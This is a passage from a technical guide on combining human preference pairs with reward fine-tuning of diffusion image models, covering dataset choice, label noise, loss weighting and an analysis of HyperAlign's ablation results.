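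| The same, but anchors pull the model towards mediocre images | Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | It limits the harm that losers do to winners | It does not resist damage that comes from the reward |
| Only likes and dislikes are available | Diffusion-KTO, perhaps with a denoising loss on liked images | It needs no pairs | Its pull fades once the model has drifted far |
| The winners have a style that the reference rarely produces, or memory is short | MaPO | It needs no reference model | It does not protect abilities missing from the pairs |
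| The run is short and uses no separate reward | Plain Diffusion-DPO | It raised most automatic scores on SDXL | Errors on winners can rise unnoticed |

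## Choosing the human pairs

A preference term can only pull the model towards images that people were shown, so the choice of data determines what the term protects. The available collections differ in who voted, which models made the images and how carefully the organisers checked the votes. Several popular reward models were also trained on the same collections, which limits what the pairs can add as a second loss.

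### The main collections

Pick-a-Pic records the choices of people who were making pictures for themselves. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, describe a web app in which a user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app replaces the losing image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The first public version has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. For the second version, *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs on 58,960 prompts, whereas Kirstain and colleagues mention more than a million examples, probably because the lower figure leaves out ties.

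The first of the three versions of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD) holds about 25,000 choices by Discord users among Stable Diffusion images. For the second, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 labellers and 7 checkers, as described in *Human Preference Score v2*. A labeller ranked a group of four images for each prompt. Each ranking gives six pairs, so the 107,515 training groups produced 645,090 comparisons. A smaller test split, in which ten people ranked every group, brings the total to 798,090. The abstract gives 433,760 as the number of image pairs, but the counts in the body show that it is the number of images. Many of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public log of what users typed, where 28.5% of prompts contain the word "artstation". The team used ChatGPT to rewrite these DiffusionDB prompts as plain sentences with fewer style words.

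*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) extended the series to 1.17 million comparisons and added images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, along with 57,759 high-quality photographs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, after each had agreed with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. For the Midjourney part of the set, which has 331,955 images, the label is instead the user's own pick from four images.

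ImageReward's 137,000 expert comparisons cover only about 9,000 prompts. According to Wu, Hao and colleagues, both the prompts and the images come from DiffusionDB.

By far the largest set belongs to Arena, a website where visitors compare images from two unnamed models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 5 million of its votes (5.6 million in one passage) for *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026). They did not use the votes as a preference term, and they do not explain how they treated ties. They announce the release of 1,000 of their training prompts but do not mention releasing the votes, so most developers cannot currently use this set.

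| Set | Choices | Who chose | Source of the images | Period | Form of the choice | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 583,747 (v1), 851,293 (v2) | Users of a web app | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, SDXL variants | Paper from May 2023 | Two images, tie allowed | Yes |
| HPD v2 | 798,090 | 50 hired labellers | 9 models (4 in the training split) and photographs | Paper from June 2023 | Ranking, no ties | Yes |
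| HPD v3 | 1.17 million | Hired annotators, Midjourney users | 16 models and photographs | Paper from August 2025 | Two images, low-agreement pairs dropped; one of four for Midjourney | Yes |
| ImageReward | 137,000 | Hired experts | Stable Diffusion, through DiffusionDB | Paper from 2023 | Pairwise comparison | Yes |
| Arena | About 5 million | Website visitors | More than 100 models | 16 April 2025 to 7 June 2026 | Two images, tie rule not given | No |

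### How reliable one vote is

Wu, Hao and colleagues measured how often annotators agreed for each pairing of generators in the test split. Agreement ranged from 62% to 93% and was higher when one generator was much better than the other. It was 92% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against the weaker GLIDE, but 65% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0. Agreement was between 62% and 71% among the image sources in the training split, including photographs. Only one person ranked each training group, so it is unknown which choices other people would have reversed.

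A rough calculation shows how noisy such labels are. Suppose two annotators agree on 65% of pairs, and each sides with the majority with probability $q$. Then $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.65$, which gives $q \approx 0.77$, so about 23% of the labels contradict what most annotators would have chosen. If some pairs are harder than others, the average $q$ is lower and this percentage is higher.

This noise matters more for a pairwise loss, because a reversed label pushes the model in the wrong direction. At the start of training, when every pair has about the same weight, the 23% of labels that are wrong cancel another 23% that are right, leaving just over half of the intended push. The noise affects a winner-only loss less, because people mostly disagree about images of similar quality, and either image is then about as good an example.

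If the noise level is roughly known, a pairwise loss can allow for it. Write $z$ for the expression inside $\sigma$ in the Diffusion-DPO loss, and $p$ for the share of people who would choose the recorded winner:

$$L = -p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z)$$

This loss has a minimum at $z = \log(p/(1-p))$, or 1.2 for $p = 0.77$, whereas the loss on a single recorded choice has none. A tie has $p = 0.5$ and a minimum at zero, so it trains the model to keep the reference model's relative preference between the two images. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore with the same targets, 0.5 for each image in a tie and 1 for a clear winner.

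Agreement figures from different papers are hard to compare. Ma and colleagues report an average of 59.9% for HPD v2 and 76.5% for HPD v3, but 59.9% is lower than every figure that Wu, Hao and colleagues give for their own test split, so the two papers must measure agreement differently. Kirstain and colleagues asked people they knew to predict what Pick-a-Pic's users had chosen. The predictors scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gives half a point when either the predictor or the user, but not both, says "tie". Part of the shortfall comes from missing information rather than carelessness, since the users had a picture in mind that the prompt may not have described. The diffusion model also receives only the prompt, so a choice based on an unstated wish is noise for training as well.

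### What to filter out

Careless voters are relatively easy to deal with. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once, and capped the number of interactions per user. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before training.

The choice of pairs should also account for repeated prompts and images. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic occur more than 50 times each and together make up 34.9% of the examples. To offset such repetition, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, and the same weighting suits a preference term. Images also repeat, because the winner stays on screen for the next comparison. The 851,293 pairs in the second version have only 237,530 different winners, which win 3.6 times each on average.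 If a loss uses only the winners and pairs are drawn at random, training will use some of these images many times.

HPD v3 keeps only pairs with high annotator agreement (90% in one passage of the paper and 95% in another). This strict threshold gives clean labels, but it also removes many near-ties between good images, including those decided by a small fault, because people agree most when one image is clearly worse. For a pairwise loss meant to limit reward over-optimisation, a slightly over-coloured losing image may be more useful than an obviously broken one.

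Most preference datasets have one vote per pair, so some researchers filter the pairs with automatic scores. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) counts 511,840 decided pairs and 71,907 ties in the first version of Pick-a-Pic. In nearly half of the decided pairs, the winner scored lower than the loser on an aesthetic predictor. In over 70%, it scored lower on either the aesthetic predictor or CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The paper raises this as a concern because training adds noise to both images. If the winner has better detail but matches the prompt less well, heavy noise hides the detail but not the mismatch. Diffusion-DPO also compares noised images, so the concern applies there too.

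The paper tried three filters, each based on the aesthetic predictor and two prompt-matching scores. It trained a reward model on the surviving pairs and then optimised Stable Diffusion 1.5 against it:

| Filter | Pairs kept | Aesthetic score | GenEval (prompt following) | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| Winner at least equal on all three scores | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
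| Winner up to 0.5 worse on aesthetics | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| Winner up to 1 worse on aesthetics | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

The middle filter gave the best PickScore with a third of the data, but moving the aesthetic cut-off by half a point changed what the final model was good at. Applying a cut-off partly replaces the voters' taste with the scorers'.

This is a serious drawback for a regulariser, because the filter discards the pairs in which people disagreed with the scorers. If the reward model scores images much as the filter does, those pairs are the most likely to counteract the reward. A developer who uses such a filter should at least choose a score that has little in common with the reward, and keep a sample of the discarded pairs to inspect.

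It is unclear how many pairs a preference term needs. Ban and colleagues varied the number of votes used to train their reward model and had an AI judge compare the fine-tuned image model with the original. The fine-tuned model's win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. Each rate comes from a single training run and has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points. Since most of the gain came with the first 100,000 votes, a developer can probably discard much of a large set, though a preference term uses the images quite differently and the results may not carry over.

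### Labels from people or from a reward model

A reward model can label pairs at almost no cost, and by simple accuracy its labels are no worse than those of a person predicting someone else's choice. PickScore correctly predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human predictors.

Annotators' errors partly cancel over many pairs, though, because one hurried annotator's wrong choice may be offset by another's opposite mistake. A reward model that overvalues glossy skin makes the same error each time. If that model both labels the pairs and supplies the reward, the loss on the pairs repeats the reward loss's mistake and gives no protection against it.

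In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) ignored the human choices in Pick-a-Pic v2, ranked the training images by HPSv2 and kept the top 500. Ordinary fine-tuning on these images raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore, aesthetic score and ImageReward, but lowered its CLIP score. They attribute the drop to the model drifting away from its text encoder. Selecting images for looks over content could also have caused it, and CLIP score did rise as they added more images. They avoided evaluating with HPSv2 because they had used it for selection.

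Such a gain from only 500 images is encouraging for anyone who has to build a set by hand. But if the reward is HPS, selecting by HPSv2 would fill the preference term with images that the reward already scores highly. The earlier test of HPS on visibly defective images suggests that some of the 500 may be defective too.

### When the reward model learned from the same pairs

PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, HPSv2 on HPD v2, HPSv3 on HPD v3 and ImageReward on its own comparisons. A developer who chooses a popular reward model and a popular dataset can easily end up regularising with the same votes that trained the reward model. Some overlaps are less obvious. HPD v3 builds on HPD v2, for example, so its pairs are not independent of an HPSv2 reward.

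The preference term can still help in this situation, because it acts on the generator directly and doesn't have to score unfamiliar images. Its winners are fixed, so a model that puts more probability on strange images has less left for the winners. If the model otherwise matches the winners perfectly, the forward KL is small when a tenth of its output is strange and reaches 2.3 when nine tenths is.

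The winning images also contain more information than the reward model learned from them. Each comparison gives the reward model at most one bit of information, namely which image won. The denoising loss depends on the whole image, so the generator gets examples of hands, lettering and shadows that people found acceptable.

Finally, the reward model did not fit all the votes. PickScore's training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples, less than one pass through the data, so it can hardly have memorised the pairs. It probably misjudges nearly as large a share of them as of the test pairs. On the misjudged pairs, a pairwise loss works against the reward, even though both come from the same votes.

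The preference term cannot correct biases in the votes. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred SDXL images made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with 3. The guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt steers sampling, and high values tend to deepen colour and contrast. If Pick-a-Pic's users like this look more than other people do, PickScore rewards it and the winning images have it, so adding the preference term would strengthen the bias. The term also cannot make up for subjects that nobody asked for, since a type of prompt missing from the votes is missing from both losses.

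New voters do not necessarily solve the problem. Ban and colleagues optimised FLUX.2-dev, a large open-weight image model, against PickScore alone and against their Arena reward alone. The votes behind the two rewards came from different sites about two years apart, but under both, the images became less faithful to their prompts during training, according to an AI judge. Ban and colleagues attribute this to using a single score, which lets better looks make up for missing objects. If that is the only cause, the pairs could still help, because many winning images do contain what the prompt describes. But if voters tend to overlook missing objects, a preference term based on their votes will tend not to penalise those omissions either.

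Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user identifiers. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) groups the choices in the first version by user and holds out 50 pairs for each of the 631 most active users. A developer could likewise group the pairs by user, then train the reward model on some users' choices and use the rest for the preference term. Each prompt also has to stay on one side of the split. Splitting the pairs at random would put the same image on both sides, because the app shows a winner again in the next comparison. Even with a careful split, the images on both sides come from the same generators, and the choices come from the same kind of user.

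### A winner may still be a poor image

A vote ranks one image above one other image. Suppose each pair is drawn at random from one pool, and people always choose the better image. Both images fall in the worse half of the pool a quarter of the time, so a quarter of winners are worse than the pool's median image. Mistaken votes raise that share.

Rankings have the same problem. When an HPD v2 labeller ranks four images, the ranking gives six pairs. The best image wins three of them, the second best wins two and the second worst wins one. Keeping only the top image of each group avoids the problem and still leaves 107,515 examples in the training split.

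A pairwise loss can make use of two poor images if they differ in the right way. If the loser has a hand with seven fingers and the winner has one with six, the loss still pushes the model away from extra fingers, whereas a winner-only loss trains it to draw six. Wu, Ruan and colleagues add that a choice between two excellent images may also provide little information about preference, since both already meet the standard. Such a pair is ideal for a winner-only loss, which could use the loser as a training image just as well.

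Pick-a-Pic's images are also dated. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model* attributes "low image quality" to the dataset in general, and the winning images come from the same generators as the rest. This fits the earlier finding that training on winners alone improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made SDXL worse. If old pairs degrade a stronger model in this way, a developer could mistake the falling reward for a sign that the regulariser is working.

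Pick-a-Pic's design is a partial remedy because an image that stayed on screen through five rounds beat five challengers, which is much better evidence of quality than a single win. Including photographs and images from recent generators, as HPD v3 does, directly raises the quality of the pool. The surest test is to show people the winners beside the model's own images for the same prompts and ask which they prefer.

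### Assembling a set

1. List the votes behind the reward model and behind every score that will serve for evaluation. Look first for pairs that appear in neither. If there are none, split one collection by prompt and by voter before training anything.
2. Choose pairs whose prompts resemble the ones that reward fine-tuning will use, and whose images come from generators at least as good as the model.
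3. Remove careless voters and duplicates, and reduce the weight of prompts that occur very often. Drop ties for a winner-only loss. For a pairwise loss, drop them or give them a target of 0.5.
4. For a winner-only loss, keep the top image of each ranking or the images that won several rounds. Then show people 200 of these winners beside the model's own images. If the winners get less than about 43% of the votes, they are almost certainly worse than what the model already makes, and the set needs better images.
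5. For a pairwise loss, have several people vote again on a few hundred pairs. Their agreement gives an estimate of $p$ for the loss above. Check by eye that some losers show the faults that the reward tends to encourage.
6. Set aside a few thousand pairs, again by prompt, and never train on them. The model's denoising error on these winners shows whether it is drifting away from what people chose.

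## Training on reward and preferred images together

Joint training uses the reward loss and the preference term in every update. The two are easy to add but hard to balance, because a preference term that is too weak has no effect and one that is too strong stops the reward from improving. HyperAlign, by Xie and colleagues, is the most useful example because it reports results for the reward alone, the preferred images alone and the two together.

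### One training step

Take a winner-only preference term, a differentiable reward model and a diffusion model with small trainable LoRA adapters. One step then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and starting noise, run the sampler with the current weights and score the finished images. Keep gradients only for the last sampling step or the last few.
2. Draw a batch of winners with their own prompts. Pick a random step number $t$ and fresh noise $\epsilon$ for each winner, and mix image and noise as in ordinary diffusion training.
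3. Run the network once on the noised winners and compute the squared error of its noise prediction.
4. Backpropagate the reward loss, then the preference term multiplied by $\lambda$, and add the two gradients.
5. Shorten the combined gradient if it exceeds a set length, and update the adapters.

With GRPO, step 1 produces a group of images for each prompt, and the clipped policy loss replaces the negative score. If the run makes several updates from one set of generated images, each update needs a new batch of winners.

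Running the two backward passes one after the other saves memory, because the activations stored for the first can be freed before the second begins. Clipping should come after the two gradients are added, so that it shrinks both by the same factor and preserves their balance. Clipping each gradient separately would weaken whichever was larger.

Most samplers apply guidance by calling the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and extrapolating from the unprompted prediction past the prompted one. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the result is 7.5 times the prompted prediction minus 6.5 times the unprompted one. If the reward branch samples this way and keeps gradients for both calls, the reward changes both predictions, but a preference term that always includes the prompt regularises only the prompted one. Leaving the prompt blank for about a tenth of the preferred images, as is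 often done in ordinary training, regularises the unprompted prediction too.

### Setting λ

$\lambda$ cannot be chosen from the values of the two losses, because reward models use different scales. HPS and PickScore both estimate human preference, but in HyperAlign's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, average HPS scores lie between 0.23 and 0.32 and average PickScores between 19 and 23. A $\lambda$ that suits one would be badly wrong for the other.

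Gradients are a better guide, because they show how strongly each loss acts on the weights. The method below follows from the arithmetic of gradients, not from a published experiment. Let $g_R$ be the gradient of the reward loss and $g_P$ the gradient of the preference term before weighting. Their relative strength is

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda\,\|g_P\|}{\|g_R\|}$$

If $g_R$ has length 0.8 and $g_P$ has length 0.02, then $\lambda = 1$ gives $\rho = 0.025$ and the preference term has little effect. Setting $\lambda = 40$ makes the two terms equally strong.

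Direction matters too. Let $\gamma$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the two losses change by amounts proportional to

$$\Delta L_R \propto -(1+\rho\gamma), \qquad \Delta L_{\text{pref}} \propto -(\rho+\gamma)$$

If the gradients partly conflict, with $\gamma = -0.5$, both losses fall only when $\rho$ is between 0.5 and 2. Below 0.5 the winners' error rises despite the preference term, and above 2 the reward gets worse. With equal strength, $\rho = 1$, both losses fall unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

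The remaining choice is when to measure. A pretrained model already denoises reasonably well, so $g_P$ tends to be short at the start and to grow as the model drifts. With $\lambda$ fixed, the preference term therefore works like a spring. Suppose there is a single weight $w$, the preference term is $\tfrac{k}{2}(w-a)^2$, and the reward rises with constant slope $m$ as $w$ increases. Training comes to rest where the two gradients cancel:

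$$w = a + \frac{m}{\lambda k}$$

Doubling $\lambda$ halves the final drift. Training settles where the reward gradient and the $\lambda$-weighted preference gradient are equal in size, so a developer can choose the drift first and derive $\lambda$ from it. To do this, the developer can run reward fine-tuning alone for a while, find the last checkpoint whose images still seem sound, and measure both gradients there to set $\lambda = \|g_R\|/\|g_P\|$. The developer can then restart from the original model with that $\lambda$, and also try a third of it and three times it, since the two gradients will rarely oppose each other directly in a real network with millions of weights.

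Automatically adjusting $\lambda$ at every step to keep $\rho$ constant would stop the regulariser from pulling harder as the model drifts. In the one-weight example with $\rho$ held at 0.25, the net push is always $0.75m$ in the direction of the reward, however far the model has drifted, so training never settles.

A gradient from one small batch is mostly noise if the model is near its minimum. If the true gradient has length 0.01 and the noise at the training batch size has length 0.05, the measured length is about 0.051, five times too long, and $\lambda$ comes out five times too small. Averaging the gradient over 64 batches before taking its length reduces the measured length to 0.012. Measuring at the first step is also a mistake with LoRA, because one of each adapter's two matrices starts at zero, so the other receives no gradient.

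Adam-type optimisers divide each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant has almost no effect. If the preference term already dominates, doubling $\lambda$ mainly halves the influence of the reward, so the measured $\lambda$ is only a starting point for a search.

### Different weights for different noise levels

A single $\lambda$ can give a different balance at each noise level. HyperAlign and ReFL score a clean image that the network predicts in one jump from a noisy one:

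$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

A small change in the predicted noise shifts this image by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ times as much. This factor is about 10 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$ and the input is nearly all noise, and about 0.1 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$ and the input is nearly clean. The formula therefore amplifies the reward gradient about 100 times more at high noise than at low noise, while the plain denoising loss has no such factor. Xie and colleagues also note that early predictions are blurry, which makes their reward scores inaccurate. The reward gradient is thus amplified most where the reward model is least reliable, which is a reason to give the preference term more weight at high noise.

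Methods that backpropagate only through the last sampling step, such as DRaFT with $K=1$, get their reward gradient entirely from the low-noise end. This gradient changes the model's behaviour at other noise levels only through the shared weights. The preference term is then the only loss that measures any damage at those levels, so it should still cover the full range of noise levels.

The right weights also depend on which faults the model has developed. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey of image and video generation, that early denoising steps largely settle meaning and layout and later ones refine local detail. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that the predicted clean image, averaged over 1,000 prompts, changed most in the early steps on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger FLUX.1-dev. The preference term therefore probably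 needs more weight at high noise if the model has begun to ignore prompts or repeat one composition, and more at low noise if its images show grain or over-sharpened texture.

Published work on noise-dependent weights mainly concerns the reward loss. According to *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), GRPO-Guard, a variant of GRPO, limits over-optimisation partly by reweighting gradients according to noise level. Liu and colleagues credit GRPO-Guard with showing how the usual clipping rule fails in GRPO for flow models. This work supports the general idea of weighting by noise level but gives no weights for a preference term.

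Splitting the noise range into perhaps five bands and tracking the error on held-back preferred images in each takes little compute and shows which noise levels need extra weight. If the error has risen by 2% in four bands and 15% in the noisiest one, the noisiest band should get the extra weight.

### What the extra loss costs

In most set-ups the preference term adds little computing time, because it needs no sampling. A forward pass of the diffusion network takes roughly 1 unit of compute and a backward pass 2, so the winner-only loss takes 3 units per image. Diffusion-DPO takes 8 units per pair, because it trains on two images and runs the frozen reference model on both. The table assumes equal batch sizes and backpropagation of the reward through the last sampling step only, and it excludes compute for the reward model and the image decoder.

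| Sampling in the reward branch | Cost of the reward branch | Added by the winner-only loss | Added by Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, two calls each for guidance | 104 | 3% | 8% |
| 25 steps, one call each | 27 | 11% | 30% |
| 1 step, one call | 3 | 100% | 267% |

The extra computation is substantial only for models that generate images in one or a few steps. Developers can reduce it by using fewer preferred images per update, but this makes the gradient noisier.

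Memory need not rise much either. With LoRA, the reference model is the same network with its adapters switched off, so Diffusion-DPO does not need a second copy. The winners can be compressed and stored before training. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 512-pixel image becomes 16,384 numbers, so all 237,530 distinct winners in Pick-a-Pic v2 would take about 7.8 GB at two bytes per number. Winners smaller than the model's output should be excluded, because enlarging them makes them soft, and the loss at low noise would then train the model to produce soft images.

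### How HyperAlign combines the losses

Xie and colleagues freeze the diffusion model and train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. At each sampling step it takes the current noisy image, the step number and the prompt, and produces LoRA adapters for that step. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the adapters modify 128 attention matrices. The hypernetwork outputs 1,024 numbers for each matrix, and further learned matrices expand these into an adapter of the right shape. The hypernetwork has 0.4 billion parameters, of which training changes 0.08 billion. One set of the matrices that expand its output starts at zero, so the combined system initially behaves exactly like the original model.

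The main version, HyperAlign-S, produces new adapters at every step and takes 5 seconds per image, compared with 3 seconds for the plain model. HyperAlign-I produces them once at the start, and HyperAlign-P produces them at a few selected steps.

The reward loss is the negative score of the predicted clean image, averaged over prompts and steps:

$$L_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[R(\hat x_0, c)\right]$$

The preference term uses images that people preferred. In the notation of score functions, meaning gradients of a log-probability with respect to the image, it is

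$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\left[\eta_t\left\|\nabla_{x_t}\log p_{\theta+\Delta\theta_t}(x_t\mid c) - \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid x_0)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is a preferred image, $x_t$ is its noised version and $\Delta\theta_t$ is the adapter. Training minimises $L_R + L_G$. Despite the unfamiliar notation, $L_G$ is the winner-only loss. The score of the noised image is $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, and the model's own score is the same expression with the predicted noise in place of $\epsilon$. Substituting both gives

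$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\eta_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta_t}(x_t,t,c)\right\|^2\right]$$

No loser appears anywhere, even though the preferred images come from collections of ranked images.

The total loss has no separate $\lambda$, so $\eta_t$ sets both the overall strength of the preference term and its distribution over noise levels. Xie and colleagues call $\eta_t$ a hyperparameter but never report its value, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to search for the right balance between the two losses. If $\eta_t$ equals $1-\bar\alpha_t$, the preference term is the ordinary denoising loss. If $\eta_t$ is constant, the weight on the squared error is 100 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$ and about 1 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, so the term mainly protects fine detail. The paper reports clipping the gradient norm at 1.0, which limits the size of each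 update but does not balance the two losses.

The hypernetwork also couples the two losses less tightly. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same weights to denoise the winners and to generate new images. In HyperAlign, the adapter depends on the input, so a noised winner and a half-finished generated image can receive different adapters. Both losses still train the same hypernetwork, but in principle it could learn to denoise winners well and still produce over-optimised images elsewhere. An ordinary LoRA cannot separate the two cases so easily, so the preference term might restrain it more.

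### What the preferred images changed

Xie and colleagues trained HyperAlign-S on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several combinations of reward and data. CLIP again measures how well images match their prompts, and none of these runs used ImageReward for training.

| Training signal | CLIP | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2745 | 20.66 | 0.2500 | 0.1111 |
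| HPSv2 reward only | 0.2496 | 20.43 | 0.3128 | 0.7629 |
| PickScore reward only | 0.2498 | 21.45 | 0.2796 | 0.6450 |
| Pick-a-Pic images only | 0.2745 | 20.88 | 0.2743 | 0.5615 |
| HPD images only | 0.2734 | 20.37 | 0.2551 | 0.3314 |
| HPSv2 reward and Pick-a-Pic images | 0.2851 | 22.01 | 0.2957 | 0.7731 |
| HPSv2 reward and HPD images | 0.2765 | 21.24 | 0.2833 | 0.6627 |
| PickScore reward and Pick-a-Pic images | 0.2735 | 21.73 | 0.2842 | 0.6832 |
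| PickScore reward and HPD images | 0.2734 | 21.45 | 0.2837 | 0.6317 |

Training on HPSv2 alone produced the highest HPS score in the table, but CLIP and PickScore both fell below the original model's scores. Xie and colleagues also describe the reward-only images as visually saturated. Adding Pick-a-Pic images reduced the HPS gain by 27%, but raised CLIP above the original model's level and PickScore by 1.58 over the reward-only run. For two individual images whose scores differ by that much, PickScore predicts that a person would pick the higher-scoring one 83% of the time.

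Training on the HPSv2 reward alone lowered PickScore by 0.23 relative to the original model, and training on the Pick-a-Pic images alone raised it by 0.22. These effects add up to almost zero, but training on both together raised PickScore by 1.35. One possible reason is that the reward moves the model towards better images while the preferred images keep it from overshooting.

The most consistent finding is the recovery in CLIP score. Training on either reward alone lowered it to about 0.250, but with all four combinations of reward and preferred images it was at least 0.2734, close to or above the original 0.2745. The effect on ImageReward is less clear. It rose strongly under each reward alone, so by that measure neither run was over-optimised, and adding HPD images lowered it slightly in both cases.

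With PickScore as the reward, adding Pick-a-Pic images raised PickScore itself from 21.45 to 21.73. A regulariser that only restrained training should lower the trained reward or leave it unchanged, so the gain needs another explanation. Pick-a-Pic winners are the kind of images that PickScore was trained to score highly, so training on them could raise the score directly. The loss on these images might also correct a mismatch in the reward training, which scores blurry images predicted in one step, while the test scores finished images. The difference may also be chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs.

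Chance or uneven tuning is a plausible explanation for some of the differences in the table. The highest PickScore, 22.01, came from a run that never trained on PickScore. The three runs that did were apparently far from the highest PickScore they could have reached, so small differences between them are hard to interpret.

The results do not fit Xie and colleagues' suggestion that their default combination works well because HPSv2 leans towards matching the prompt and Pick-a-Pic towards visual appeal. Training on HPSv2 alone lowered CLIP sharply, while training on Pick-a-Pic alone left it unchanged. The results also do not show a benefit from using different sets of votes for the reward and the preference term. With either reward, Pick-a-Pic images did better than HPD images on all four scores in the table, including when the reward was PickScore, which was also trained on Pick-a-Pic.

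Used alone, the HPD images slightly lowered CLIP and PickScore, so the model learned little from them that these scores measure. They still restored CLIP when used as a regulariser. Perhaps any decent captioned images would have done the same by continuing to train the model on ordinary denoising, much as 12 million unranked web images did for Zhang and colleagues. A run that used losers or random images in the preference term would show how much the human choice adds, but HyperAlign doesn't include one.

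### What the ablation leaves open

The experiment also does not show whether preferred images restrain a model better than a KL penalty, because no run used one. No run added a pairwise loss to the reward either. Another problem is that the runs ended at different reward levels. A reward-only run stopped at an HPS of 0.2957 might have had a CLIP score well above 0.2496, and early stopping requires no extra data or compute.

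DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO that Xie and colleagues trained on the same HPSv2 reward, reached an HPS of 0.2925, almost the same as HyperAlign's combined run. Its CLIP score was 0.2748 and its PickScore 21.15, compared with 0.2851 and 22.01 for HyperAlign. HyperAlign's advantage at roughly equal reward is encouraging, but the two methods differ in much more than the preference term. DyMO, which adjusts each image during sampling and trains nothing, reached an HPS of 0.2944 and a CLIP score of 0.2901, although it takes 162 seconds per image. A method can therefore reach this reward level and still follow prompts without preferred images in its loss.

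All the scores in the ablation are automatic. The test prompts come from Pick-a-Pic, as do the preferred images used in the best-scoring runs. The paper does not report the ablation's results on prompts from HPD or a third collection, so part of Pick-a-Pic's apparent advantage over HPD could come from the similarity between its training and test prompts.

People did judge HyperAlign, but on FLUX.1-dev, and only against other methods. In that study, 100 participants compared images for 100 prompts and favoured HyperAlign for general preference, visual appeal and match to the prompt. A separate test generated 50 images for each HPD prompt and measured how much they differed:

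| Model | DINOv2 similarity (lower is more varied) | LPIPS distance (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (original model) | 0.746 | 0.538 |
| HyperAlign | 0.751 | 0.497 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.774 | 0.466 |
| MixGRPO | 0.839 | 0.390 |

HyperAlign lost less variety than the other two trained models. Neither study includes a HyperAlign run without the preference term, so the smaller loss could be due to that term, the prompt-specific adapters or a shorter training run.

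The FLUX results also show that a preference term does not always keep other scores from falling. HyperAlign-S raised HPS from 0.3072 to 0.3611, but CLIP fell from 0.2651 to 0.2602. With HyperAlign-I, which had the same kind of regularisation, CLIP fell further, to 0.2511, and PickScore also dropped below that of the original model. When Xie and colleagues added CLIP to the reward to test prompt following on FLUX, images matched their prompts better than with HPS alone. On this stronger model, the preferred images apparently did not make up for everything that HPS fails to measure.

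Training HyperAlign on Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 8 GPU-hours on H100 cards, with a batch size of 16 and about 70 GB of memory. Xie and colleagues list 192 GPU-hours for Diffusion-DPO and 216 for DanceGRPO. They do not report how much of HyperAlign's training time was spent on the preference term.

### Preference training first, reward training second

Large developers generally use rewards and preference data in separate stages. Wu, Yang and colleagues examined ten technical reports on leading image models from April 2025 to April 2026 and found that combining DPO with GRPO had become the usual approach for the final phase, although the GRPO variants differed widely. Others use only preferences. Baidu, for example, trained ERNIE-Image with DPO and anchor losses but no separate reward.

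In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes training a 20-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on a relatively large scale, then a smaller round of GRPO for fine adjustments. The team says it used DPO for the larger stage because DPO trains on stored images and so takes less compute than GRPO, which has to generate and score new ones throughout training.

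The annotation addresses two weaknesses of public datasets. Qwen-Image generates several images for each prompt from different random seeds, and annotators pick the best and the worst. The pairs therefore contain the model's own typical faults, and the gap in quality is wider than between two random images. Annotators can also declare all the images unsatisfactory, which prevents poor images from being used as winners. Some prompts come with a high-quality reference image. If the generated images differ greatly from it, annotators mark the worst one as the loser. The reference image can then serve as the winner, so the model also learns from images better than its own.

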